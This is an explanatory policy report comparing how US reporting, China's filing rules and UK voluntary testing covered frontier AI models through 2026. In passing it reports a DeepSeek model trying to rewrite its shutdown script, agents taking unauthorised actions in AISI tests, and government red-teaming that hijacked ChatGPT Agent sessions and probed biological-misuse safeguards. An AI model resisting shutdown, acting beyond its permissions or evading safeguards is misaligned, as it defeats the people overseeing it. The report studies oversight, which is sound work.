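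## Which developers and releases each system could reach

The US reporting duty began with training, China's filing duty began with a public launch, and UK testing began with the developer's consent. As a result, each system covered different developers and different uses of a model.

### One model, four uses

Heron, an invented model, has two trillion parameters and learns from 25 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, training it takes 6 × (2 × 10¹²) × (2.5 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the general threshold in the US order. A cluster at the order's size threshold would need about 87 days to train it at 40% utilisation. No developer had trained a model that large by the end of 2023.

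Heron's developer could open a chatbot to the public at home, offer it only to customers abroad, publish the weights, or keep the model for its own staff. The table shows what each government would have learned, when, and what it could have done under the rules of late 2023. The developer is American in the US and UK columns and Chinese in the Chinese column. In the UK column, "home" means a service open to people in the UK.

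The duty in the US column was about to begin. The Commerce Department sent its first surveys to selected companies in January 2024, according to *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a note by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

| Use of Heron | US order | China's Interim Measures | UK voluntary testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public service at home | Training plans, weight security and red-team results, from the planning stage. No power to stop the launch | The company's self-assessment and officials' own tests, before launch. Can withhold acceptance, inspect or suspend | Its own test results, before or after launch, if the developer gives access. Can warn the developer and others |
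| Service only abroad | The same reports. No power to stop the launch | Nothing. No power under the Measures | The same, if the developer gives access. Can also warn the countries concerned |
| Open weights | The same reports. No power to stop publication | Nothing about the files themselves. Can require a filing from a company that builds a public service on them in China | Its own test results, with consent before publication and without it afterwards. Can warn, but not recall copies |
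| Use inside the company | The same reports. No power to restrict the use | Nothing. The Measures exempt it | Only what the developer volunteers. Can advise |

Only the US design covered models that were never released outside the company. China required official clearance before a model reached the public, which neither of the other countries did, but only for one of the four uses. The UK could examine American models that no British law covered, but it needed the developer's consent to do so before release.

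### Who counts as a domestic developer

The US order required "companies" to report but didn't say where they had to be located. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the draft of a permanent rule, covered US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. An American company would therefore be covered even if it trained its model abroad. The draft's definition of a company also included universities and research centres. Even so, officials expected the rule to apply to no more than 15 companies, according to Wilson Sonsini.

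A French company that trained Heron in France would have had nothing to report under the draft, even if millions of Americans used its chatbot. The US government had tied the reporting duty to the developer and the training run, not to sales in the US.

China's Interim Measures instead apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, wherever the provider is based. A Chinese developer that moved its headquarters to Singapore would still need to comply if it served mainland users. Under Article 20, the authorities can in practice block a foreign service that breaks the rules, but this gives the developer a reason to change its model only if it wants the Chinese market.

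A developer's location made little legal difference in the UK, because neither British nor foreign companies had to submit models. The UK also had few developers to regulate. City AM's *UK is of 'marginal relevance'* quotes Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister and Meta executive, as saying that nobody trains a large language model in the UK. Google DeepMind is based in London, but a company can train its models elsewhere.

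### A service offered only abroad

If the American developer offered Heron only to customers in Brazil, its reports to the Commerce Department would be exactly the same.

The Chinese developer could open the same Brazilian service without filing. Qian notes that overseas operations fall outside the registry, which officials designed to monitor AI's effect on public discourse and social stability within China. Bit Wise suggested that some companies might launch abroad while waiting for their filing at home, which would give foreigners a model that Chinese officials had not yet accepted for their own public. Exempting overseas services makes sense if the concern is what people in China read, but less sense if the danger is a model that helps hackers, who can attack Chinese computers from anywhere.

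AISI would again depend on the developer's cooperation. But the UK Government planned to share test results abroad, so a British test could in principle help Brazil even if the service were not sold in Britain.

The US order also tried to cover foreign developers who rented American computers. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The report would identify the customer and the training run. Cloud companies would also have to stop foreign resellers from offering their services unless the resellers passed on the same information. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024) adds that cloud companies would need a programme for verifying foreign customers' identities, much as banks do.

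These rules would have been easier to avoid than the duty on US developers. A US company had to report once it passed either the compute threshold or the cluster threshold. The interim test for foreign customers, in the text the White House sent to Congress, required both more than 10²⁶ operations and a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. A foreign developer could have rented a cluster half that size and trained Heron in about 174 days instead of 87, and the cloud company would have had nothing to report. The rules would not have covered a developer that used its own chips in its own country.

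None of this was in force at the end of 2023. The department published its proposal in January 2024, and Steptoe told clients in *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* that the proposal imposed no immediate obligations.

### A model that stays inside the company

Before selling the Heron model to anyone, a company can use it to search for flaws in other people's software or to help design a more capable successor.

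The US government would at least have known that Heron existed, who held the weights and how the company protected them. But the order covered training, security and test results, and did not clearly cover how staff used a finished model. Officials might have learned nothing about Heron's work on its successor until the company planned the next large training run. The 2024 draft would have narrowed this gap by letting the department ask about any activities or risks that raised national security concerns.

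In China, Article 2 exempts research and internal use. Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead* (2023), a law firm's reading of the final text, described this exemption as a way to encourage innovation. Qian points out that the registry also omits non-public research, including military work.

Who counts as "the public" is less clear. Article 22 treats companies that provide a service through a programming interface as providers. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that regulators read the scope fairly broadly and that it may include some products meant only for businesses. The text of the Interim Measures does not settle whether the Chinese developer would have to file if it gave Heron to 200 selected companies, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 in 2026. This could matter a lot for the most dangerous models, because developers are most likely to restrict models they consider too risky for a general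 launch.

AISI had the weakest position here. The tests discussed at Bletchley were timed around a model's release, and a model for internal use has no release date. The Ada Lovelace Institute wrote in May 2024 that three of the four major developers had not given AISI the early access it had asked for, even to models on their way to market. A company has even less reason to show the government a model it doesn't intend to sell. The regulator that the institute called for in 2026 could demand access to Heron, but the conditions on public release that MLex described would not affect a model kept inside the company.

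### When the developer publishes the weights

Publishing the weights takes Heron out of its developer's control, and none of the three governments had a rule made for that moment.

The American developer would have reported its training plans and test results as usual and then posted the model's weights. Reports on who possessed the weights would have been much less useful once anyone could have a copy. The White House's order warned that people could remove the safeguards from a model with public weights. In response, it gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and write a report with recommendations.

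The US position did not change much afterwards. Cheung and Wang (2026) note in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Biden's January 2025 export rule did not restrict published weights, and that the Trump administration rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect.

It was also unclear whether the US duty applied to people who modified Heron. The order's interim threshold covered any model "trained using" more than 10²⁶ operations. On a literal reading, a start-up that downloaded Heron and spent a few thousand dollars on further training would have a model above the threshold. Under the 2024 draft, the start-up would not have to report, because each training run was counted separately. That spared small companies a pointless burden, but it also meant that nobody would have to tell the government about a version of Heron with its safeguards removed.

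In China, whether a developer must file depends largely on what counts as a service. Model files on Hugging Face, the American website where most developers share open models, produce nothing until somebody runs them. So the most natural reading is that a Chinese developer could post Heron there without filing, as long as it did not also offer a chatbot in China. A Chinese company that built a public chatbot from the files would have to comply, but someone who ran Heron privately at home would not.

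A Chinese court has divided responsibility in a similar way. Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation* describes a copyright case before the Hangzhou Internet Court about a platform that let users generate pictures of the superhero Ultraman. The court held that the platform had a duty to take care over what users generated because it had adapted an open-source model, offered the result directly to users and made money from it. The court tied this duty to modifying a model and selling a service, not to publishing the original model, though the case concerned copyright rather than dangerous abilities.

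In practice the filing still affects many published weights, because most leading Chinese developers also run a chatbot in China. If a developer satisfies the CAC by training its model to refuse certain questions, anyone who downloads the weights gets those refusals too, though further training can remove them. If it uses a filter on its own servers instead, the download doesn't include the filter.

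ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that Concordia AI, a safety organisation, tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite the script for shutting it down. The model tried to in 40% of cases without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them. Officials who tested only the hosted version would see the lower rate, while people who downloaded the weights could face the higher one.

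AISI can test a model without the developer's permission only if the weights are open, because its testers can then download them like anyone else. They can also retrain the model or switch off its safeguards, which many developers of closed models do not allow. The UK Government included open-source systems in the institute's work from the start. But once the weights are public, it is too late to ask the developer to delay the release, and if the testers find a serious danger they can only help potential victims prepare.

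### The Chinese releases of 2026

Moonshot, a Beijing developer, put its Kimi K3 model online on 16 July 2026. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) says the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a well-known coding leaderboard within a day. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. Until then, it could have withdrawn Kimi K3 or repaired it for everyone, but afterwards it could change only its own copy.

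*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) cites independent measures that put Kimi K3 within one generation of the leading US models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* (Webster, 2026) quotes a joint US–UK government analysis that rated the hacking abilities of recent Chinese models well below those of the best American ones, but found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

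Such releases are a substantial part of the market. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported Hugging Face's finding that Chinese models accounted for 41% of language model downloads on the site over the previous year.

A model's size gives some protection against misuse. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, so a user needs at least 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold it. An engineer at the Chinese developer Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that few people could run such models on a threatening scale, and that the only country that could, the United States, already had better ones. This is fair about individuals, but a criminal group can rent chips, and developers keep finding ways to get similar abilities from smaller models.

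Webster, a Stanford scholar of Chinese technology policy, argues that the Chinese government has not decided how to balance openness and control. At a conference in Shanghai the day after Kimi K3's launch, President Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing, and also for greater awareness of risk and better measures against losing control of AI. Article 3 of the Interim Measures likewise gives development and security equal weight.

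Webster is sure that the government could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, by legal or other means, and concludes that officials did not consider the risks of Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 or Zhipu's GLM-5.2 unacceptable. Webster thinks political dissent is unlikely to change their minds, because the authorities monitor the Chinese internet so closely that a dissident with a powerful model would struggle to reach many people unnoticed. A cyberattack or a demonstration that a model could help make a pathogen seems more likely to do so. Officials may also think they have time, since Chinese models trail American ones by about six months and any new danger should appear in the United States first.

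The claim about the government's power is plausible, though Webster gives no example of officials blocking a release. Moonshot and DeepSeek need the authorities' goodwill to run their services in China, so an informal warning might be enough to stop a release. The conclusion about officials' views is less certain, because they may have accepted the risk of Kimi K3 or may not have examined it closely before the weights were public.

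Some Chinese scholars want to replace this informal power with rules. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed requiring a filing for basic open models, and both export controls and a security assessment for frontier ones. Under this proposal, technology central to national security would normally stay closed. Cheung and Wang think officials are moving towards such a tiered system. They also cite a report that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Kimi K3 came out after news of those meetings, so any limits had evidently not prevented open releases at that level.

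A company may keep its weights private for reasons other than obeying the government. Alibaba withheld the weights of its strongest Qwen 3.6 model earlier in 2026. Webster attributes this mainly to Alibaba's cloud business, which earns more when customers use the model on its servers. Alibaba resumed publishing its top model's weights with Qwen 3.8.

DeepSeek's own policy of 3 December 2026 requires separate approvals for offering a model as a service and for releasing its weights, so a model approved for the company's website may still not be approved for download. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes the policy as a framework that can restrict the release of weights. DeepSeek will compare each new model with the strongest model already available to download and with leading closed models. The first comparison helps show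 how much danger a release would add, since withholding a model does little good if an equally capable one is already public.

The Interim Measures lack this check, but DeepSeek will apply it to itself. The policy appeared seven weeks after the Chinese ministries proposed export licences for large models, so official pressure may have contributed. DeepSeek also had its own reason to act, because Concordia AI had published its shutdown test about a week earlier.

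## Whether information changes a release when government cannot block it

Officials who received a report under section 4.2 of the US order, or a test result from AISI, had no power to block the model's release. Defenders of reporting and testing think the information gave governments influence over developers anyway. Critics think a developer can listen to officials' concerns and still release the model on schedule.

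### How knowledge could become leverage

Kolt and colleagues (2024) call information "the lifeblood of good governance" in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Officials can use it to apply quiet pressure, as Adam Thierer had warned the House Oversight Committee.

*Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) describes OpenAI's comments on the draft of a permanent US reporting rule. The company asked the Commerce Department to use the reports only to ensure that safe, reliable and effective AI remained available. This request suggests that OpenAI thought officials could act on the information, since it would otherwise have had little reason to ask for a limit.

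Governments can also publish what they learn, so that customers and journalists put pressure on the developer, and they can use it to decide what to buy. The Commerce Department said in its draft rule that reports on security would help it decide which models were safe enough to build into products essential to national defence. A developer that wanted defence business would have a reason to fix its security weaknesses.

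The slowest route is through later law. Like Turner Lee, Bullock saw reporting as a first step towards regulation.

Critics can reply that all these routes need more than information. Quiet pressure works only on a company that cares what officials think. Publicity requires permission to publish, which US officials mostly lacked because the Defense Production Act made the reports confidential. Procurement matters only to a developer that wants government contracts. A new law can take years, while developers release new models every few months.

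Another weakness of reporting is that it gives a developer no new reason to change its mind about a release. The developer already knows the test results it sends to Washington, and it has already decided that the model is safe enough or that the launch is worth the risk. A government tester, however, may tell it about a weakness it missed.

### What companies reported under the US order

In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to "compel" developers of the most powerful systems to report vital information, especially safety test results, according to Mintz's *Biden's AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones* (2024). Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told an interviewer that the government wanted to know systems were safe before their release and that companies "need to meet that bar" (Carrier Management, 2024). However,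 section 4.2 of the executive order did not require systems to meet a safety standard before release.

The Commerce Department sent out a mandatory survey on 26 January. Its *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) confirms that companies told the department about their red-team results, plans to train powerful models and large computing clusters.

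The department did not say how many companies had answered, which models they had described or what the tests had found. It also did not say whether officials had asked any company to change or delay a model. The reports remain confidential, so a private request could have worked without the public knowing. Public information shows that the government learned something, but not that any developer acted differently as a result.

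The order also had little chance to affect a release. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model in its dataset of notable models to take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Grok-3 was released in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order. Epoch AI counts only publicly known models, so a developer could have trained a larger one in secret.

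Grok-3 probably fell under the order for a while. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about a month on a cluster at the order's size threshold, and developers need more time after that to refine and test the model. xAI must therefore have planned the run, and probably did most of the training, before 20 January 2025. It is not public whether xAI told the Commerce Department about the run.

If no model in use was above the threshold, it is also unclear which models the reported red-team results covered. The survey went to companies that officials had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. These companies may have described smaller models or early versions of larger ones.

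### The quarterly rule that never took effect

The survey collected information once. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024). Every quarter, companies would email the department about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including any planned for the next six months. The department would reply with questions, which companies would have to answer within 30 days. They would have seven days to answer any follow-up questions.

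The department estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that the model threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". It expected the rule to take the companies 5,000 hours a year in total. Divided equally among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one person's work.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI objected to the basic idea of the rule. Anthropic mainly wanted to report twice a year instead of four times and to have more time to answer questions. Bullock took this as a sign that a court challenge was unlikely. It may also mean that the developers did not expect the rule to interfere much with their releases.

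The timetable would have made it hard for officials to intervene early in some cases. For example, a company might decide on 20 April to start a 35-day training run on 1 May. Having missed the 15 April notification date, it would not have to report the run until 15 July. If the department sent questions the day it received the report, the answers would be due on 14 August. By then the company would have finished training the model ten weeks earlier and might already be selling it. Most large runs take longer to plan, so officials would usually have heard earlier. But the draft did not require a company to wait for the department to read its answers before releasing a model.

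In October 2024 Bullock expected some version of the U.S. Department of Commerce's proposed rule to take effect unless the next administration scrapped it. Trump revoked the underlying order three months later. In February 2026 an online tracker of federal rules still listed the rule as a proposal and showed no final version.

### What government testers found

The testing record is more informative because developers and testers have published some of the results. In 2024 the AI Security Institute began joint tests with the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI. That autumn and winter they examined OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Both models are now far behind the frontier, and the tests mattered mainly because they showed that two governments could examine an unreleased model together.

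OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two projects. In the first, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf. CAISI's team had early access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released version. The team found two weaknesses that at first seemed useless to an attacker, then combined them with an attack that tricked the AI itself to take over a user's session in about half of its attempts. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

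In the second project, from May to August 2025, AISI attacked prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI turned off some protections for the testers and let them read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by changing how it enforced its rules or by retraining its classifiers. AISI judged that the safeguards as a whole had become substantially stronger.

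AISI and CAISI also attacked several versions of the classifiers protecting Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. Whittaker reports in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that Anthropic changed its system's design and improved its filters in response.

Most of these accounts come from the companies, and both they and the institutes benefit from presenting the work as a success. OpenAI's testing of biological safeguards also took more than 5,000 hours and involved several outside groups, so someone else might eventually have found some of the problems AISI found. Even so, the fixes closely followed specific government findings, and the one-day repair is hard to explain unless a government finding prompted it.

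In April 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested what Anthropic's Mythos Preview could do, not how well its safeguards worked. AISI had built a simulated company network in which an attacker needs 32 steps to take full control, and estimated that a person would need about 20 hours. It reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in three of ten attempts and completing an average of 22 steps across all ten. The model also solved 73% of separate expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

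The next month the AI Security Institute tested a newer version of the same model, which finished the simulation in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three of its ten attempts. That difference could easily be chance, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before. A government that tests a model only once, before its launch, can underestimate what later versions can do.

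| Test | Change to the model or its safeguards | Change to the release |
|---|---|---|
| Joint US–UK tests, late 2024 | None known | None known |
| CAISI on ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Fix within one business day | None, because the product was already on sale |
| AISI on OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | Repeated fixes over about three months | None known |
| AISI and CAISI on Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | New design and better filters | None known |
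| AISI on Mythos Preview, 2026 | None known | None known; Anthropic had already restricted access |

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, before AISI published its results, according to OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI may have shared some findings privately before that. But Anthropic had its own reasons to withhold the model from the public, so the test mainly changed what the British government knew. The government no longer had to rely on the company's word that the model was unusually good at hacking.

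The 2025 projects are good evidence that testers can improve a product, but weaker evidence that they can influence a developer who disagrees with them, because OpenAI could make the repairs without giving up a launch. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release. The public cannot see what developers did about most of them.

So far, publicity has had little effect on releases. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a NIST event and found 139 new ways to break them. NIST never published the results, reportedly because of political pressure (The Decoder, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*), so the findings could put little public pressure on the companies.

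### The two-week delay of GPT-5.6

No public account describes a developer cancelling a launch because of a government test. The closest case to a delay is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6, which began in June 2026 with a limited preview that the US government had requested.

*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that around 20 organisations were approved. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) explains that OpenAI sent officials the names of customers and the officials gave feedback. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The general release came on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

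Information seems to have changed this release. OpenAI said that it did not prefer a staggered launch and that this should not become the long-term default. Its own tests had also led it to conclude that the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety policy, so its own rules probably would not have required the restriction. But the government may not be the reason for all 13 days, because OpenAI had planned two more weeks of human attacks on the model's safeguards before the wider launch.

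Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission for the launch. A White House official denied this: "No such permission is required or granted." The official pointed out that Trump's executive order of 2 June forbids mandatory licensing of AI models, and said that companies alone decide when to release them.

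The request to OpenAI came two weeks after the Commerce Department's export directive to Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the situation an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime".

If these critics are right, the GPT-5.6 case is little evidence of what information can do by itself. A British official with the same information could have made the same request, but with much less leverage.

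### Delays that companies chose

Developers postponed several other models in 2026, and in each case they gave their own findings as the reason.

In August OpenAI slowed the development and release of its Astra model. Internal tests could not rule out critical hacking abilities, so OpenAI's safety policy required stronger safeguards before the company went further. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay. The government apparently learned of the decision from OpenAI and did not prompt it.

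The next month OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). On 30 November Anthropic postponed its latest frontier model by six weeks to build new protections against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company might wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

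These delays support part of each side's case. Test results can hold up a frontier model even when no law requires it. But these results reached people who had the authority to stop the launch, and in August those people had a written policy to follow. AISI wanted something similar for governments, and in 2024 it began working on thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that should trigger particular actions. A threshold would make a test result harder to ignore, although a company that sets its own can also change it.

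Political pressure may have affected the timing. OpenAI announced the September delay the day before AI executives were due to meet Trump, when companies were already under pressure over the misuse of their models. This does not show that officials had asked for the delay.

Government testers may also have contributed indirectly. In August, AISI caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions during laboratory tests, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. OpenAI's researchers raised the problem of unauthorised behaviour a month later, though OpenAI did not link the two. Anthropic's response is better documented. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that after an incident in one of AISI's tests, Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring.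 The incident changed how Anthropic tested its models, but the company still released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September.

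## Whether China's checks on content also cover dangerous capabilities

Chinese officials can keep a public chatbot offline until its developer fixes a problem, which American and British testers could not do. This power protects people from the most feared dangers of frontier models only if officials look for those dangers. They arise from a model's capabilities, meaning what it can do or help someone else do, such as break into a computer network, make a biological weapon or escape human control. China's published tests mostly concern content, meaning what a model says.

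### The 31 risks

TC260-003, the technical document from February 2024, is the best public guide to what a filing covers. TC260 wrote it for companies preparing their self-assessments and as a reference for the regulators who judge those assessments. Its appendix sorts 31 risks into five categories.

| Category | Risks | What it covers | Closest frontier danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, harm to national security or the country's image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, harmful falsehoods, other illegal content | Help for terrorists or hackers, on a broad reading |
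| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health, other kinds | None |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Intellectual property, business ethics, trade secrets, unfair competition, other violations | Theft of secrets, at most |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Health, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy, personal information, other rights | Physical harm, on a broad reading |
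| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful answers in fields such as medicine and critical infrastructure | None |

The first category comes closest to the frontier risks, but its item on terrorism is about promoting terrorism, so a chatbot could explain how to grow a pathogen without violating that item. An official could still object that the answer endangers national security or breaks some other law. The items on national security and other illegal content are broad enough to cover weapons and malicious code, but they don't require developers to test for either.

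The discrimination category has the most items and no connection to frontier risks. The commercial category mainly covers copyright, secrecy and fair competition. The fourth category covers danger to people's physical health, so a developer could reasonably include questions about weapons, but it could also ask only about bad medical advice.

The fifth category covers the danger of inaccurate and useless answers. A model that helps an attacker shut down a power station poses almost the opposite problem, because the danger comes from its answers being accurate and useful.

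None of the 31 items mentions cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, deception by the model, or loss of control. TC260-003 does address these dangers elsewhere, in a general clause under which providers should be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and should focus on the risk that people will use AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

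The clause has no test attached to it. The self-assessment has to cover only chapters 5 to 8 of the document, and the clause is in chapter 4, so a company could complete its report without mentioning malware or weapons.

The minimum numbers of test questions also favour content. Developers need at least 50 general questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two categories, but only 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so developers can choose how to allocate the other 870 of the required 2,000. A careful company could use them to test whether a model helps with hacking. The list of sensitive keywords and the set of questions that a model should refuse have to cover only the first two categories.

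### What changed in 2025

The national standard that replaced TC260-003 in November 2025 lists the same 31 risks. The Standardization Administration of China turned the appendix containing the list into reference material, but the main text still uses the list to define a safe answer. The main text no longer includes the clause on malware, weapons and self-copying.

The new standard adds some security checks. Developers must regularly inspect their models for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave when given a particular input. They must also watch for users who try to manipulate the model with malicious inputs. These checks protect a model against tampering and manipulation, but they don't measure how well the model itself can hack.

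The drafters may have dropped the clause because frontier risks had moved to other documents. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes a September 2024 safety framework written under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The framework did not rule out that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A second version a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control.

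In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents. Under these, developers have to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Chinese regulators have therefore written about loss of control in more detail than might be expected of a censorship office. But the guidelines are a framework of principles and don't include a test that provincial officials can run before accepting a filing.

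### The argument that the power transfers

Supporters of the Chinese design can accept all of this and still argue that the hardest part is done. Officials already test chatbots before launch. Because the Interim Measures set no criteria for refusing a filing, the CAC could apparently add hacking tasks to its tests and withhold acceptance until the developer improves its safeguards. This might not take long, since TC260-003 appeared about six months after the Interim Measures took effect.

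The procedure has also adapted to new products. The 2025 standard has a section on models that run on a user's device. Among the new filings for September and October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China separately counted three services for phones and one that imitates human interaction.

China's national computer emergency response team and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft both technical documents. Both organisations are likely to have staff who could judge whether a model is a useful hacking tool. Assessing whether a model could help someone make biological weapons would require different specialists.

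Officials also have a growing reason to act. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in the CAC's own journal that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber were signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (Gulf News, 2026) reports that the hacking ability of the best models was changing how Beijing saw the dangers of AI. A Chinese model with the same skills would also threaten Chinese networks.

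The argument has a legal weakness, because the duty to file still depends on whether a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people. The CAC repeated this criterion in its November 2026 notice. The criterion covers any popular general chatbot, whatever danger officials are worried about, but it may not cover a specialised tool that finds software flaws for corporate customers, even if that tool is much more dangerous. The CAC could probably add capability tests for general chatbots without a new law, but it might need one for the specialised tool.

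### How a dangerous model could pass

Suppose a developer puts 1,000 general test questions to a new chatbot, and 20 of them are about growing a dangerous pathogen. The chatbot answers all 20 correctly and in detail, and gives safe answers to the other 980. It still passes, because 98% of its answers are safe and the pass mark is 90%.

A percentage is a poor measure of help with weapons, because a single good answer may be enough to cause serious harm. It is more reasonable for offensive remarks, where one more does limited harm. An official would surely object to those 20 answers whatever the score, but would have to ask the questions first to see them.

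A chatbot that refuses all 20 questions may still have the dangerous knowledge, so Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks for versions without safeguards. A Chinese official with an ordinary test account would learn that the chatbot refuses to discuss hacking, but not how well it could hack if someone got round the refusal.

Loss of control is even harder to examine this way. A model that answers politely and follows instructions in conversation can behave differently when it runs for hours as an agent with access to other software.

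Critics can also argue that officials are likely to care most about political risks. Chen Yixin listed six major risks from AI, and the first was the threat to political, institutional and ideological security. Within hours of its launch, a chatbot that insults the country's leaders can embarrass the official who accepted it, because any user can post a screenshot. If the same chatbot is good at finding software flaws, nobody may notice for months, and investigators may never be able to trace an attack back to it.

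The central government also wants its AI companies to grow. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, judged that the leadership was concerned about safety but that innovation was its immediate priority. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* adds that everyone with enough technical knowledge to brief the government has a stake in the AI race. An official who wanted a demanding hacking test might have to rely on advice from the companies that the test would delay.

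The Chinese police have made a similar criticism of the companies. During 2026, the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau had local police inspect AI models and services already filed or registered. On 6 December it reported that most operators were still concentrating on making their models "say fewer wrong things" and lacked reliable control over how outputs and data were passed on and used. The bureau urged them to get better at recognising and blocking high-risk requests.

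It also described filing as an admission procedure, not proof of safety. This description supports Matt Sheehan's view that filing works like a licence, but it also warns companies not to treat an accepted filing as a certificate. The inspections covered ordinary data protection and network security as well as AI, so they are not direct evidence about weapons or loss of control. But they suggest that passing the content tests has not led companies to check much beyond what those tests cover.

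### What Chinese testers have examined

Some Chinese organisations test models outside the filing system. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated think tank, released its first safety evaluations in April 2024, according to *Abandoned?*, an issue of ChinAI, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter on Chinese AI.

Some of CAICT's early topics came close to loss of control, such as "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity", which ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* mentions. The benchmark's update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up. CAICT had extended the benchmark to AI agents by the second quarter of 2026, according to ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)*.

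Other CAICT work is closer to cyber risks. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes CAICT's July 2025 results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, which were apparently tested on the safety of their coding abilities. CAICT rated two of them high risk, nine medium risk, three low risk and one "controllable". It has anonymised most of the results it reports, so customers often cannot tell which models did badly.

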